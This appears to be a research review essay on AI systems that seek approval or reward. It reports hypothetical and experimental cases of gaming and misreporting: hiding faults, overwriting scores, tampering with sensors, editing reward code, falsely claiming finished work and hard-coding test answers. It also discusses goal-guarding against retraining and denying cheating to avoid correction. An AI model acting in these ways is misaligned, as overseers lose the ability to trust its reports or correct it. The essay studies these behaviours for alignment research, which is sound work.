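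Lasting approval has another weakness, because an agent can raise the manager's opinion next year by changing the manager's standards. For example, it might persuade the manager over several months that backups are old-fashioned. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) argues that current training methods give agents an incentive to make people's future preferences easier to satisfy. Changing the manager's values also makes the true return harder to define, since this year's values and next year's would give different answers.

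### Other aims close to reward

In a January 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen argued that reward on the current episode is one of several similar aims that training could produce. An AI might instead want the credit that training gives to each action, or want to be the system that developers end up using, whatever its score. He calls AIs with any of these aims *fitness-seekers*.

Caring about more than one episode can change an agent's choice. Suppose the AI faces the same situation on five evenings before the audit. Hiding the fault each time scores 45 in total. Overwriting the score each time gets 50 if nobody notices, but only 10 if the developers notice after the first evening and stop the training for good. If the probability that they notice then is $q$, and there is no risk later, overwriting gets $50 - 40q$ on average, which beats 45 only if $q$ is below one in eight. An agent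 that cares only about tonight's score overwrites it whatever $q$ is.

*Confession training* is a more realistic example. In a separate episode, developers ask a model to report what it did in an earlier one, and reward it for honesty. An agent that wants reward only on the current episode will confess to cheating, but one that also cares about later episodes may deny it so that developers don't fix the weakness it exploited. Woodruff and Mallen (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, use this case to argue that training will often penalise longer-run reward-seeking.

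Woodruff and Mallen take seriously the possibility that an AI that wants reward would care about reward beyond the current episode. Much of the text that language models learn from treats an AI model as one character with one name, so a model may count every copy of itself as "me" and care about all of their rewards. It could also learn to *goal-guard*, which means behaving in training so that training doesn't change its aim. For near-future systems that want reward, Woodruff and Mallen tentatively give a 55% chance to caring only about the current episode, 25% to caring about later ones and goal-guarding, and 20% to caring about later ones without goal-guarding. These are personal estimates, based partly on a guess that such systems won't be very good at goal-guarding.

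An AI could also want something narrower than reward on the episode. In MONA's programming task, an agent that wants the highest total reward for the episode writes easy tests, because its program will pass them. An agent that wants only the credit MONA gives to its current action has no reason to prefer easy tests to varied ones. Redwood Research thinks this narrower aim may be safer, because an AI can do little damage with a single action.

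Developers could look for agents that want reward in the current episode with what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*. They give the AI control of its own training process in an isolated system and tell it the truth about the situation. An agent that cares only about this episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects to be withdrawn afterwards. An agent that wants to be deployed would refuse, and so might agents that want lasting approval, long-run reward or the intended outcome. If an AI passes by refusing, developers therefore learn little about which of these aims it has. The test also depends on the AI believing the offer. If developers discard every system that fails, they may end up selecting systems that want to be deployed.

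### A failure that the rater can't see

All three agents want the CUDA installation to succeed, because success gives the highest true return, approval and score. They act differently only if it fails. The agents that want approval tonight or reward this episode then hide the failure, unless the rater is suspicious enough that logging the error openly would get them more approval or reward. The intended-value agent logs the error no matter how trusting the rater is.

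The agent that wants lasting approval has to think about what the user will discover. Someone who installs CUDA will probably try to use it within a few days and discover any failure the agent hid. This agent therefore logs the error unless it expects the user to blame something else.

### A good act that looks bad

When CUDA will probably fail to install, the best choice is to stop after installing the driver, although a suspicious rater takes this for a hidden failure. An agent that wants the intended outcome stops there and accepts the low rating. Agents that want approval tonight or reward in this episode attempt the CUDA installation openly.

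Waiting a year to rate the assistant may not help here, because nobody sees the failure it avoided and the rater may never learn that stopping was right. By contrast, the rest of the game showed how good AlphaGo's strange move was, so an agent that wanted lasting approval would have had reason to play it.

Agents can also explain their actions to the rater. In the NumPy example, agents that want approval or reward produce a detailed log if the rater is sceptical. The intended-value agent installs the package without the detailed log, unless the rater's doubts would lead to some further loss. It might also withhold information for well-meant reasons. Leaving out the log earns it a lower rating, so further training will push it away from the behaviour that was best for the user.

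### A sensor that the agent can alter

In the SmartVault, the agent that wants the intended outcome guards the diamond and keeps the camera working, since an accurate picture helps the owner. If putting up a screen that deceives the owner is more reliable than stopping thieves, the agents that want approval tonight or reward this episode both put up the screen, because the owner's judgement becomes the score.

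Suppose the pedestal also sits on a scale whose readings never affect the score. An agent that wants reward this episode has no reason to falsify them, but one that wants approval does if it expects the owner to check the scale before judging. An agent that wants lasting approval has reason to falsify every record someone might consult later, including records that don't exist yet. Evidence outside the training signal is therefore more likely to expose an agent that wants reward this episode than one that wants lasting approval.

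An agent's behaviour depends on whose approval it wants. If a program turned the camera's picture into the score, a reward agent could use a screen that the owner would recognise immediately, but an agent that wanted the owner's approval could not. Mallen also describes an AI that wants above all for developers never to notice anything they would want to fix. This AI would prefer a screen that nobody ever discovers.

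A reward agent has less opportunity to tamper with sensors and scores when its episodes are short. An AI scored after one short job has little time to gain control of the system that records the score. Redwood Research is more concerned about an AI that treats months of work as a single episode, because gaining control could then be a practical way to raise its reward.

### Harm after the episode ends

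Agents that want immediate approval or reward within the current episode would make the same false claim about 8K as the chatbot that sold televisions. They don't want to harm the customer, and would give good advice if it earned the same rating. But if the customer discovers tomorrow that the purchase was a bad one, that is too late to reduce the approval or reward these agents want.

An agent that wants lasting approval tells the truth about the television, because the customer will find out what it can do. It has less reason to be careful when giving advice on pruning an apple tree. A poor crop next summer could come from frost, insects or bad advice, and the gardener may never connect it with the chatbot. Only the agent that wants the intended outcome cares about harm that nobody will trace back to it. An agent that wants reward over many episodes cares about the crop only if a disappointed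 gardener would come back and give lower ratings.

Developers could change the reward agent's incentives by correcting old scores when harm is discovered later. Tonight's score would then depend partly on what people discover next year, which gives the agent a reason to avoid harm that people will discover, or to keep them from discovering it. Making an AI sensitive to later scores also carries a risk. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that someone else could promise such an AI a high reward in return for help against its developers. That person could easily keep the promise if they later controlled the training system.

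### A task that nobody will rate

The intended-value agent does unrated work as carefully as rated work. The other agents' behavior is harder to predict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that without a grader, the approval a reward-seeking model was tracking is undefined. An agent with no other aim would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

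Redwood Research considers two ways such an agent might act. It might behave as if it were still in training, however strong the evidence against this, and try to guess what a rater would have wanted. Training could favour this habit, because an agent that relaxes whenever it thinks nobody is scoring it will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. Alternatively, its desire for reward might fade as it becomes surer that no score is coming, and it would then act on its other motives. Redwood Research also worries that a capable AI might start to reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results.

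More often, people will rate a task but be unable to check most of it. Redwood Research's main example is AI safety research, where developers may want to rely on AI labour but can't easily tell a sound argument from one that is merely plausible. An agent that wants approval or reward will put its effort into whatever the rater might check. The result may look thorough but still have serious mistakes in the parts that are hard to verify.

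### Why the same training fits several aims

Mallen and Shlegeris explain that a model's aims are uncertain because training selects for whatever patterns in the model lead to high-scoring behaviour, and at least three kinds of motivation can do so equally well. A model may want the score or something close to it. It may have a long-term goal of its own and seek high scores because it needs to survive training to pursue that goal. Or it may have many narrow drives that happen to produce high scores together.

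*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as the goals consistent with the rewards in training, and assumes that an agent learns one of them. If the AI in the backup example trained only on days when everything worked, all four of its possible aims could belong to this set. If it also trained on evenings when hiding a fault scored 9 and repairing it scored 6, the intended aim would no longer fit the rewards.

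Training on flawed ratings therefore works against an agent that wants the intended outcome, but Mallen and Shlegeris don't think this rules that agent out. Real training doesn't find every high-scoring behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without cheating in ways that would have scored well, because they never tried them. What a model learned from human text before reinforcement learning also affects its aims, and developers can make the intended aim more prominent at that stage.

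Byrnes is more pessimistic. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that, in training, punishing an AI for lying is indistinguishable from punishing it for getting caught. Suppose the backup AI faces 100 faults and could hide 10 of them without raters noticing. Repairing all 100 scores 600, while repairing 90 and hiding those 10 scores 630. If it could hide only one unnoticed, hiding that one would still score 3 points more than repairing everything.

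Byrnes doubts that developers could teach the AI to dislike hiding faults by setting traps for it. He compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner learns which escapes fail but still wants to get out. Byrnes expects an AI that writes scientific papers to want to impress its graders more than to write good papers, although his argument doesn't depend on this. He is mainly concerned with future systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning, and he doesn't think current language models fit that description.

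### Is reward-seeking an end or a means?

In work for Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an automatic test or a monitor that checks the model in use. A model may seek reward in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

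The definition also covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Both try to please the grader while it is present. If the grader lost its power over them, only the second kind would have no reason to keep seeking approval.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, suggests using this difference as a test. Researchers would change a model's beliefs about whether its graders can affect its long-term goals, and see whether it behaves differently. The follow-up describes current reward-seeking as probably an end in itself, but says the team's results so far are consistent with both explanations.

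In the backup example, the agents that hide the fault and the agent that overwrites its score would all count as reward-seeking under this definition. The definition is useful for finding models that respond to their graders instead of to what developers want. But it doesn't separate approval from reward, a distinction that matters in the most prominent objection to the idea that AIs will want reward.

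### Turner's objection

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with reward doesn't by itself make reward the agent's goal. Reward determines which of the agent's computations the training algorithm strengthens. If a robot gets a reward after picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. Those may have been a response to seeing rubbish nearby, with no thought of reward.

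Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The backup table doesn't quite test this, because the open repair also earns a score of 6. A cleaner test would give the repair a score of 0 and leave overwriting at 10. A reward optimizer would then overwrite the score, while an agent with a trained habit of fixing faults would still fix them, even if reward had created the habit.

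The objection is strongest for behaviour that never occurred in training, such as an AI overwriting its own score, because the AI has never been rewarded for it. Training may have taught the AI to hide faults, but whether it will overwrite its score when it gets the chance depends on why it hid them. If it was only following a habit of writing reassuring reports, it has no reason to touch the score, but if it was looking for any way to score higher, it does.

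Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But language models are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

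Some of the disagreement is about what "reward-seeker" means. Mallen counts an AI as a reward-seeker if it wants to do well by the training criteria, even if it doesn't care about the score itself. Such an AI could still refuse to overwrite its score. Højmark and colleagues found that one OpenAI model's tendency to side with its grader rose during reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the view that such models merely repeat fixed habits. But this doesn't refute Turner's claim, because an agent that wants approval would also side with the grader. The two sides disagree most clearly about what an AI would do if it could raise its score in a way that no rater would approve of.

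### Mixed motives and trained habits

A real system may have several motives. Suppose the backup AI gives weight w to the true value and 1 − w to the recorded score. Repairing the fault is then worth 6 + 2w to it, hiding the fault 9 − 14w and overwriting the score 10 − 10w. When w is 0.2, these values are 6.4, 6.2 and 8. If the AI can't reach the score, it repairs the fault openly and looks like an intended-value agent. If it can, it overwrites the score. An AI that passes up one way to raise its score may therefore still take a more rewarding one.

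The same AI may behave better when nobody is rating it. If it thinks the score counts only with probability $q$, and reduces the score's weight to match, it prefers the repair to overwriting whenever $q$ is below one half. Below that point, its weak wish to do good work outweighs its reduced wish for a score. An AI with a weak wish for power could become more dangerous in the same circumstances.

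Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares an AI that is partly motivated by reward to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog obey a trainer who has food, but it also makes the dog less helpful when the trainer can't see what it is doing or when there is food on the floor nearby. Developers might therefore get better work from such an AI by giving it a high score regardless of what it does. In the backup example, a guaranteed score of 10 would make all four options score the same, so any positive weight on true value would lead the AI to repair the fault. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) describes a way to deliberately train a model to have both the intended aim and a wish for a high score, which developers can easily satisfy.

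An AI might also want to help but have the wrong idea of what people want. Mallen describes one that sees itself as a helpful assistant and has learned from training that users want whatever earns reward. It would hide the fault because it thinks the manager would prefer that. If the manager convinced it otherwise, it would start repairing faults openly even if hiding them still scored 9, whereas a reward agent would keep hiding them.

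An AI acting from a trained habit would behave differently again. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip", without reasoning about how the grader works. Such a habit may appear only in familiar situations. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that cheated on programming tasks but behaved well in conversation. Suppose the manager announced that hidden faults would score −10 from now on. An agent that wanted approval or reward, and believed the announcement, would stop hiding them that evening. An AI with a habit of writing cheerful reports would probably keep writing them until further training weakened the habit. It would also be unlikely to discover that it could overwrite the score, because it was never trying to raise it.

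## Would an AI that shares its user's goals ever withhold information?

Even an AI that wants exactly what its user wants will sometimes do best by showing the user less, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Developers therefore can't treat all hiding as a sign of a bad aim, although in the backup example only agents that wanted approval or reward had a reason to hide the fault.

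### One goal, two views of the world

An *assistance game* is a model of a person and an AI assistant who act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the person knows what earns the reward, so the assistant has to learn this from the person's actions. The game is *partially observable* if each of them may see only part of the world. A pair of policies, one for each player, is *optimal* if no other pair earns more reward on average.

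In an assistance game, the assistant's success depends on the real reward, not a rating, so it gains nothing by merely looking good. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) therefore say in *AssistanceZero* that these games remove incentives for deception.

An example from Emmons and colleagues supports this. An assistant can try to install CUDA with logging off, which is the default, or turn logging on first. The installation works half the time either way. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user shouldn't run it. With a log, the user can run it only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its failures, whereas training on ratings can teach an assistant to hide them.

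Finding an optimal pair of policies is impractical in most large games, but approximate methods are improving. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for learning near-optimal policies in repeated assistance games.

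### Showing less to tell the user more

Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effects on the world and earn the same immediate reward, but tell the user more. One observation tells the user more than another if you could produce the second from the first alone, but not the first from the second. For example, a full list tells the user more than a shortened copy, because you can make the copy by crossing out lines but can't recover those lines from the copy. An assistant that skips a report to get more work done isn't interfering, because writing the report would have changed how much work it did.

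Suppose a user asks for a list of the CUDA versions they can install. Only some of the available versions are compatible with the user's other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can't send a message and can only remove versions from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user who sees the full list has a one in four chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the user is certain to choose correctly, without knowing that the assistant shortened the list. In every optimal pair of user and assistant policies for this game, the assistant interferes with what the user sees.

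This incentive disappears if the user sees everything the assistant sees. It also disappears if the assistant can send the user unlimited messages with no downside, because it can then show the full list and say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real messages meet this condition, since they take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

### Why extra information seems to hurt

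In decision theory, free information never makes a single rational decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. The CUDA list seems to be an exception, because the user does worse with the full list and doesn't know which part to ignore.

Emmons and colleagues resolve the puzzle by looking at the assistant's whole policy. If the user knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible. They can't infer this from the full list, so the full list is no longer more informative. The assistant therefore interferes only if we judge its action apart from its policy.

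They prove that every partially observable assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the level of its policy. In the proof, if another policy would have the same effects and give the user more information, the assistant can switch to it without changing the pair's payoff, because the user can deliberately blur the extra information and act as before. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, similarly find that more information never lowers the shared payoff in a game about switching an AI off, although it can make the AI defer to the person less often.

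The theorem requires a user who can play their part in the right pair, however strange that part is. Two more incentives to interfere arise when the user acts more ordinarily.

### Finding out what the user wants

Suppose a user has to choose between two computers for a job. Each uses either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by either AMD or Intel. The user cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant knows neither preference. The assistant will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the user.

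If both computers on offer today are CPU machines, the user's choice reveals only which brand they like. The assistant can learn more by making one of them look like a GPU machine. In Emmons and colleagues' example, today's choice is worth up to 1 and the later one up to 10. With even odds on each preference, the two approaches compare as follows:

| The assistant... | Today's choice | Later choice | Total |
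|---|---|---|---|
| shows both computers accurately | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| makes one look like a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

Because of the false display, the user ends up with a random brand and loses half a point today, but the assistant can make the right choice later.

A user who acted optimally could make the false display unnecessary by using today's choice as a code, such as picking the first computer if they prefer GPUs. But few people would pick a computer they like less to send a signal that nobody had agreed on. The incentive also disappears if the user and the assistant can exchange messages effortlessly, because the user can simply state the preference. Messages from the assistant alone don't help, since the user has the missing information. For one decision, the assistant could obviously just ask, but Emmons and colleagues are interested in assistants that make so many decisions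 that constant questions would be a burden.

People can sometimes teach an assistant through more natural choices. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. The person can add a block at the side, which fits both shapes, or on top, which fits only one. Suppose the person wants the shape that needs the side block, and the robot initially gives this shape a 25% chance. If the robot assumes the person is choosing as if they worked alone, seeing a side block can raise its estimate to at most 40%. If it assumes the person is trying to teach it, it can reason that they would have put the block on top if they had wanted the other shape. It can then infer the right shape from the side block, without any false display by the person.

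### Sparing the user a harder choice

The third incentive can arise when the user makes mistakes, even if neither side has private information. For example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies the better setting without giving its value.

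Emmons and colleagues model the user's choices with the same S-shaped curve used in RLHF, so the user makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With β at 1, a user who reads the summary expects a gap of 4 between the settings and picks the worse one about 2% of the time. A user who reads the manual almost never picks the worse one when the gap is 7, but does so 27% of the time when it is 1. On average, the user earns 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the helpful assistant shows the summary.

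The user does slightly worse with the manual only because learning how little is at stake makes them careless. The manual's length has no effect, since the model doesn't include reading time or confusion. The result also depends on how error-prone the user is. A less reliable user, with β at 0.25, earns about 3.26 with the manual and 2.92 with the summary, so the assistant should show them the manual. A user who never makes mistakes earns 4 with either page, so the assistant has no incentive to withhold the manual.

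In another model, from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people can do worse with an AI's help than alone, partly because they treat its information as new when it overlaps with what they already know. Better training or a better interface may reduce that mistake without the AI withholding anything.

### When hiding destroys useful information

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the assistant can't pass on what it knows without hiding something the user knows. Each of five products has two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The user sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the user chooses among the rest by the quality they can see. The assistant's best policy is to hide the products whose other quality it expects to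 be lowest.

The extreme cases are simple enough to calculate exactly. These are the average values of the chosen product when the assistant sees the other quality of two products:

| Products hidden | User picks at random | User always picks the best by what they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the user picks at random, the assistant should hide four products, which amounts to making the choice itself. It should hide only one if the user judges the visible quality perfectly, because hiding more would make too little use of what the user knows.

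How many products the assistant should hide also depends on what it knows. If it sees none of the other qualities, each product it hides makes the careful user worse off. If it sees all five, hiding two or three is best and earns about 1.42. The simulations, with 30,000 trials, covered users between these extremes and showed the same trade-off. The results apply only to this one game, with a simulated user who draws no conclusions from a product's absence.

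### Interference and deception

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a user can hold *calibrated* beliefs even when the assistant hides things. If a user's beliefs are calibrated, the things they think are 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that a user who knows the assistant's policy and how the game works can form such beliefs, so hiding things makes this user less certain but not systematically wrong.

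The user's beliefs can be calibrated even with the false GPU display. Suppose the user knows that half of the GPU machines the assistant displays are real. They will then give each one a 50% chance of being real. Someone who wants a GPU should still pick a displayed GPU machine, so the assistant still learns their preference.

But a user who doesn't know the policy and assumes the shortened CUDA list is complete will install the right version and wrongly believe that the others aren't available. This belief does no harm in the game, where only the installation counts, but it could if the user passed it on to a colleague who needed one of the missing versions.

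Omissions can mislead people even when every statement is true. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a conversation in which a potential donor came to believe, wrongly, that a charity had already helped 100 children. The false belief came from what the donor wasn't told, so the count of false statements was zero.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, counts an omission as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact mattered, and leaving it out would give the user a false understanding in that context. By this standard, the short summary of the settings isn't concealment, but the shortened CUDA list might be. The false GPU display would be a falsehood, even if the assistant meant it to help.

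### Telling the motives apart

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes an AI that shares its supervisor's goals but stays silent about a hazard because the supervisor wouldn't act on a warning. Hiding information is therefore weak evidence that an AI wants approval or reward.

An AI may also withhold information to keep its user's secret, and may deceive others in doing so. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had AI agents assign work in a simulated company. Two employees had privately said that they didn't want to work with a colleague who had harassed them, and other agents pressed the two employees' agents for reasons. An agent could protect the secret honestly by declining to explain. Yet of the 135 agents that ran on open-weight models and tried to avoid the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. Stronger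 instructions about confidentiality cut the share of agents that revealed the secret from 71% to 1%.

How often an AI sends each message may not reveal its motive. In the *Friend or Foe* (2025) model, a hostile AI sends each message as often as a helpful one would. For example, it might shorten the CUDA list just as often but remove the compatible versions, and the user would have to check which versions worked to tell the difference. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves more generally that behaviour alone can't show how harmful an AI believes its own actions to be.

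Knowing what the AI hid and who benefited helps in judging its aims. An assistant that shares the user's goals has good reason to leave out CUDA versions that won't work, but not to hide a failed installation from someone about to rely on it. Hiding the failure is therefore much stronger evidence of a bad aim, though it could also be a trained habit.

Developers could also let the assistant and the user exchange messages freely. The assistant would then no longer need to hide things to share what it knows or to learn what the user wants. If it still hid things, developers should look for another explanation. The hiding wouldn't prove that the assistant has a bad aim, because the theorems guarantee only that some optimal pair of policies avoids interference, and a short summary might still help a user who makes mistakes.

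*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a more direct test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made that action just as good for the agent. If developers guarantee that the user will get a compatible CUDA version whatever the list shows, an assistant that shortened the list for the user's sake no longer has a reason to. If they instead guarantee a high rating, an assistant that wanted approval has no reason to shorten the list, but the helpful one still does. The test works only if the assistant believes the guarantee and adapts to it. An assistant that shortens the list out of trained habit might keep doing so under either guarantee.

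Shkolnikov (2026) ran a related test in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* on two open-weight models playing a trader who had used an illegal tip. One model's preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher when its manager didn't already know about it than when the manager did, and the other's was 13 points higher. Misleading the manager was therefore part of the reason for the denial, although the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. Telling the models to maximise returns also increased their preference for denial, even when denial would forfeit the gains. Shkolnikov couldn't establish whether the concealment served a goal of the model's own or one that came from the prompt or its training data.

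## Do language models exploit what their raters miss?

Language models often produce outputs that mislead raters about things the raters can't easily check. Establishing why is harder. The weakest evidence shows only that a model's output misleads. Stronger evidence shows the model reasoning about its grader. The strongest comes from experiments in which the grader and the user want different things and the model does what the grader wants.

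Only that last kind helps much to distinguish an agent with the intended values from one that wants approval or from one that wants reward. Any of these three agents could produce a misleading output. Such an output could also come from a mistake, or from imitating the overconfident way people often write.

### Ten minutes to judge a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small open models with standard methods and compared each with the version it started from. One model answered questions about passages several thousand words long and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

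| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built from judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

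Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. They cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. They don't mean that training made the models mislead judges on another quarter of all questions.

Approval corresponds to apparent return and correctness to true return, so if approval of programs rises by 14.3 points while correctness hardly changes, average overestimation minus average underestimation must have risen by about 14 points.

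The raters missed different things in each task. In the programming task, the reward depended on only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to resemble the judges, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed every test that a judge wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made judges more likely to run tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but the judge's tests found errors only in the starting model's program.

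The readers could see the entire passage but were short of time. Both versions of the model made up evidence. The starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsense, while the trained model produced plausible statistics and self-consistent arguments.

A control experiment suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled judges far less often. The judges weren't making less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540). These results don't show that the models had any concept of a judge.

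### From a checklist to the reward code

In the other well-known experiment of that year, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with deliberate loopholes, starting with flattery and political agreement. In a later task, the model hadn't finished a checklist of jobs but earned a reward if the file showed them as done, so editing the file was a simple form of sensor tampering.

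At the end of the series, the model could see and edit the code that calculated its own reward. It had never been trained to edit this code, but it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those, it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A model that hadn't gone through the series never edited its reward code in 100,000 trials.

Wen and colleagues object that the rewards in this experiment were flawed on purpose, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has such effects. The experiment does show that gaming can spread from a checklist to the reward itself, which is relevant to Turner's argument that training doesn't make reward the goal. But the rate is low, and a model whose consistent goal was reward, and which noticed the opportunity, would presumably have taken it more often than once in 730 trials.

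### Claims of finished work

By 2025, developers were measuring similar behaviour in their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3, the model it replaced, on tasks that neither could properly complete. Some programming tasks needed network access that didn't exist, some web tools returned only errors, and some questions were about charts that the testers had removed. The testers counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

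OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test in which a question calls for a web search but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't admit that the tool was unavailable. In an Anthropic test, a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. The figures here come from a summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026).

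| Test | What someone reading only the final message would miss | Newer model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming with an impassable obstacle | the work isn't done | GPT-5: 17% | o3: 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | the tools returned nothing usable | GPT-5: 11% | o3: 61% |
| Question about a missing chart | the model never had the chart | GPT-5: 9% | o3: 87% |
| Question that needs a search | no search took place | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% |
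| Summary of a failed coding session | tests fail and features are missing | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% |

The testers could detect all this because they had set up the obstacles. A user or training grader who saw only the final message would often have to rely on the model's own account.

The newer model does much better in every row, but the rows aren't comparable, and OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke the behaviour. It also tested GPT-6 Astra without the standing instructions its products use to discourage false reports. Progress hasn't been steady. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after GPT-5 and still hid the missing search more than three-quarters of the time, although the two tests differ. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is more capable than Fable 5 but did slightly worse, at 6.0%. According to Digital Applied, Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a design decision than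 to flag it.

Rates in ordinary use are much lower. OpenAI had a monitor read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, in a large sample of realistic conversations. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On an internal test set, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If deception is rarer in real conversations than in that test set, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

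OpenAI considers it possible that these false reports come from graders that couldn't see what happened, because a model that tricks a fallible grader gets a high reward. In the missing chart example, suppose the grader compares only the final answer with an answer key, and a guess is right one time in five. Guessing then earns 0.2 on average and admitting that there is no chart earns nothing, so training favours the guess. But OpenAI also points to deceptive text in the data used before reinforcement learning, and the rates in the table aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct or whether both are.

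A task's instructions can also make false reports more common. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs when its instructions contained an ordinary goal and in 21% when they strongly emphasized the goal. With the strong goal, GPT-5 typically reasoned explicitly that the goal took priority before it deceived. On this test o3 made false reports in at most 1% of runs, even though it made more false claims than GPT-5 on OpenAI's tests. A model's rate of one kind of false report therefore seems to be a poor guide to its rate of another.

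### Programs that pass the tests they can see

Software tests allow a cleaner measurement because researchers can show an agent some tests and hide others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined those features in ways the written specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would check a query that does both.

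Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The largest gap grew with project size, from 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines to 100 points among those with more than 25,000. In the 100-point case, an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one.

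Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. One agent clearly did this, because its "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that recognised the test inputs and returned stored answers. Most of the gap is harder to interpret. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, as one would expect if they were just worse at building large systems.

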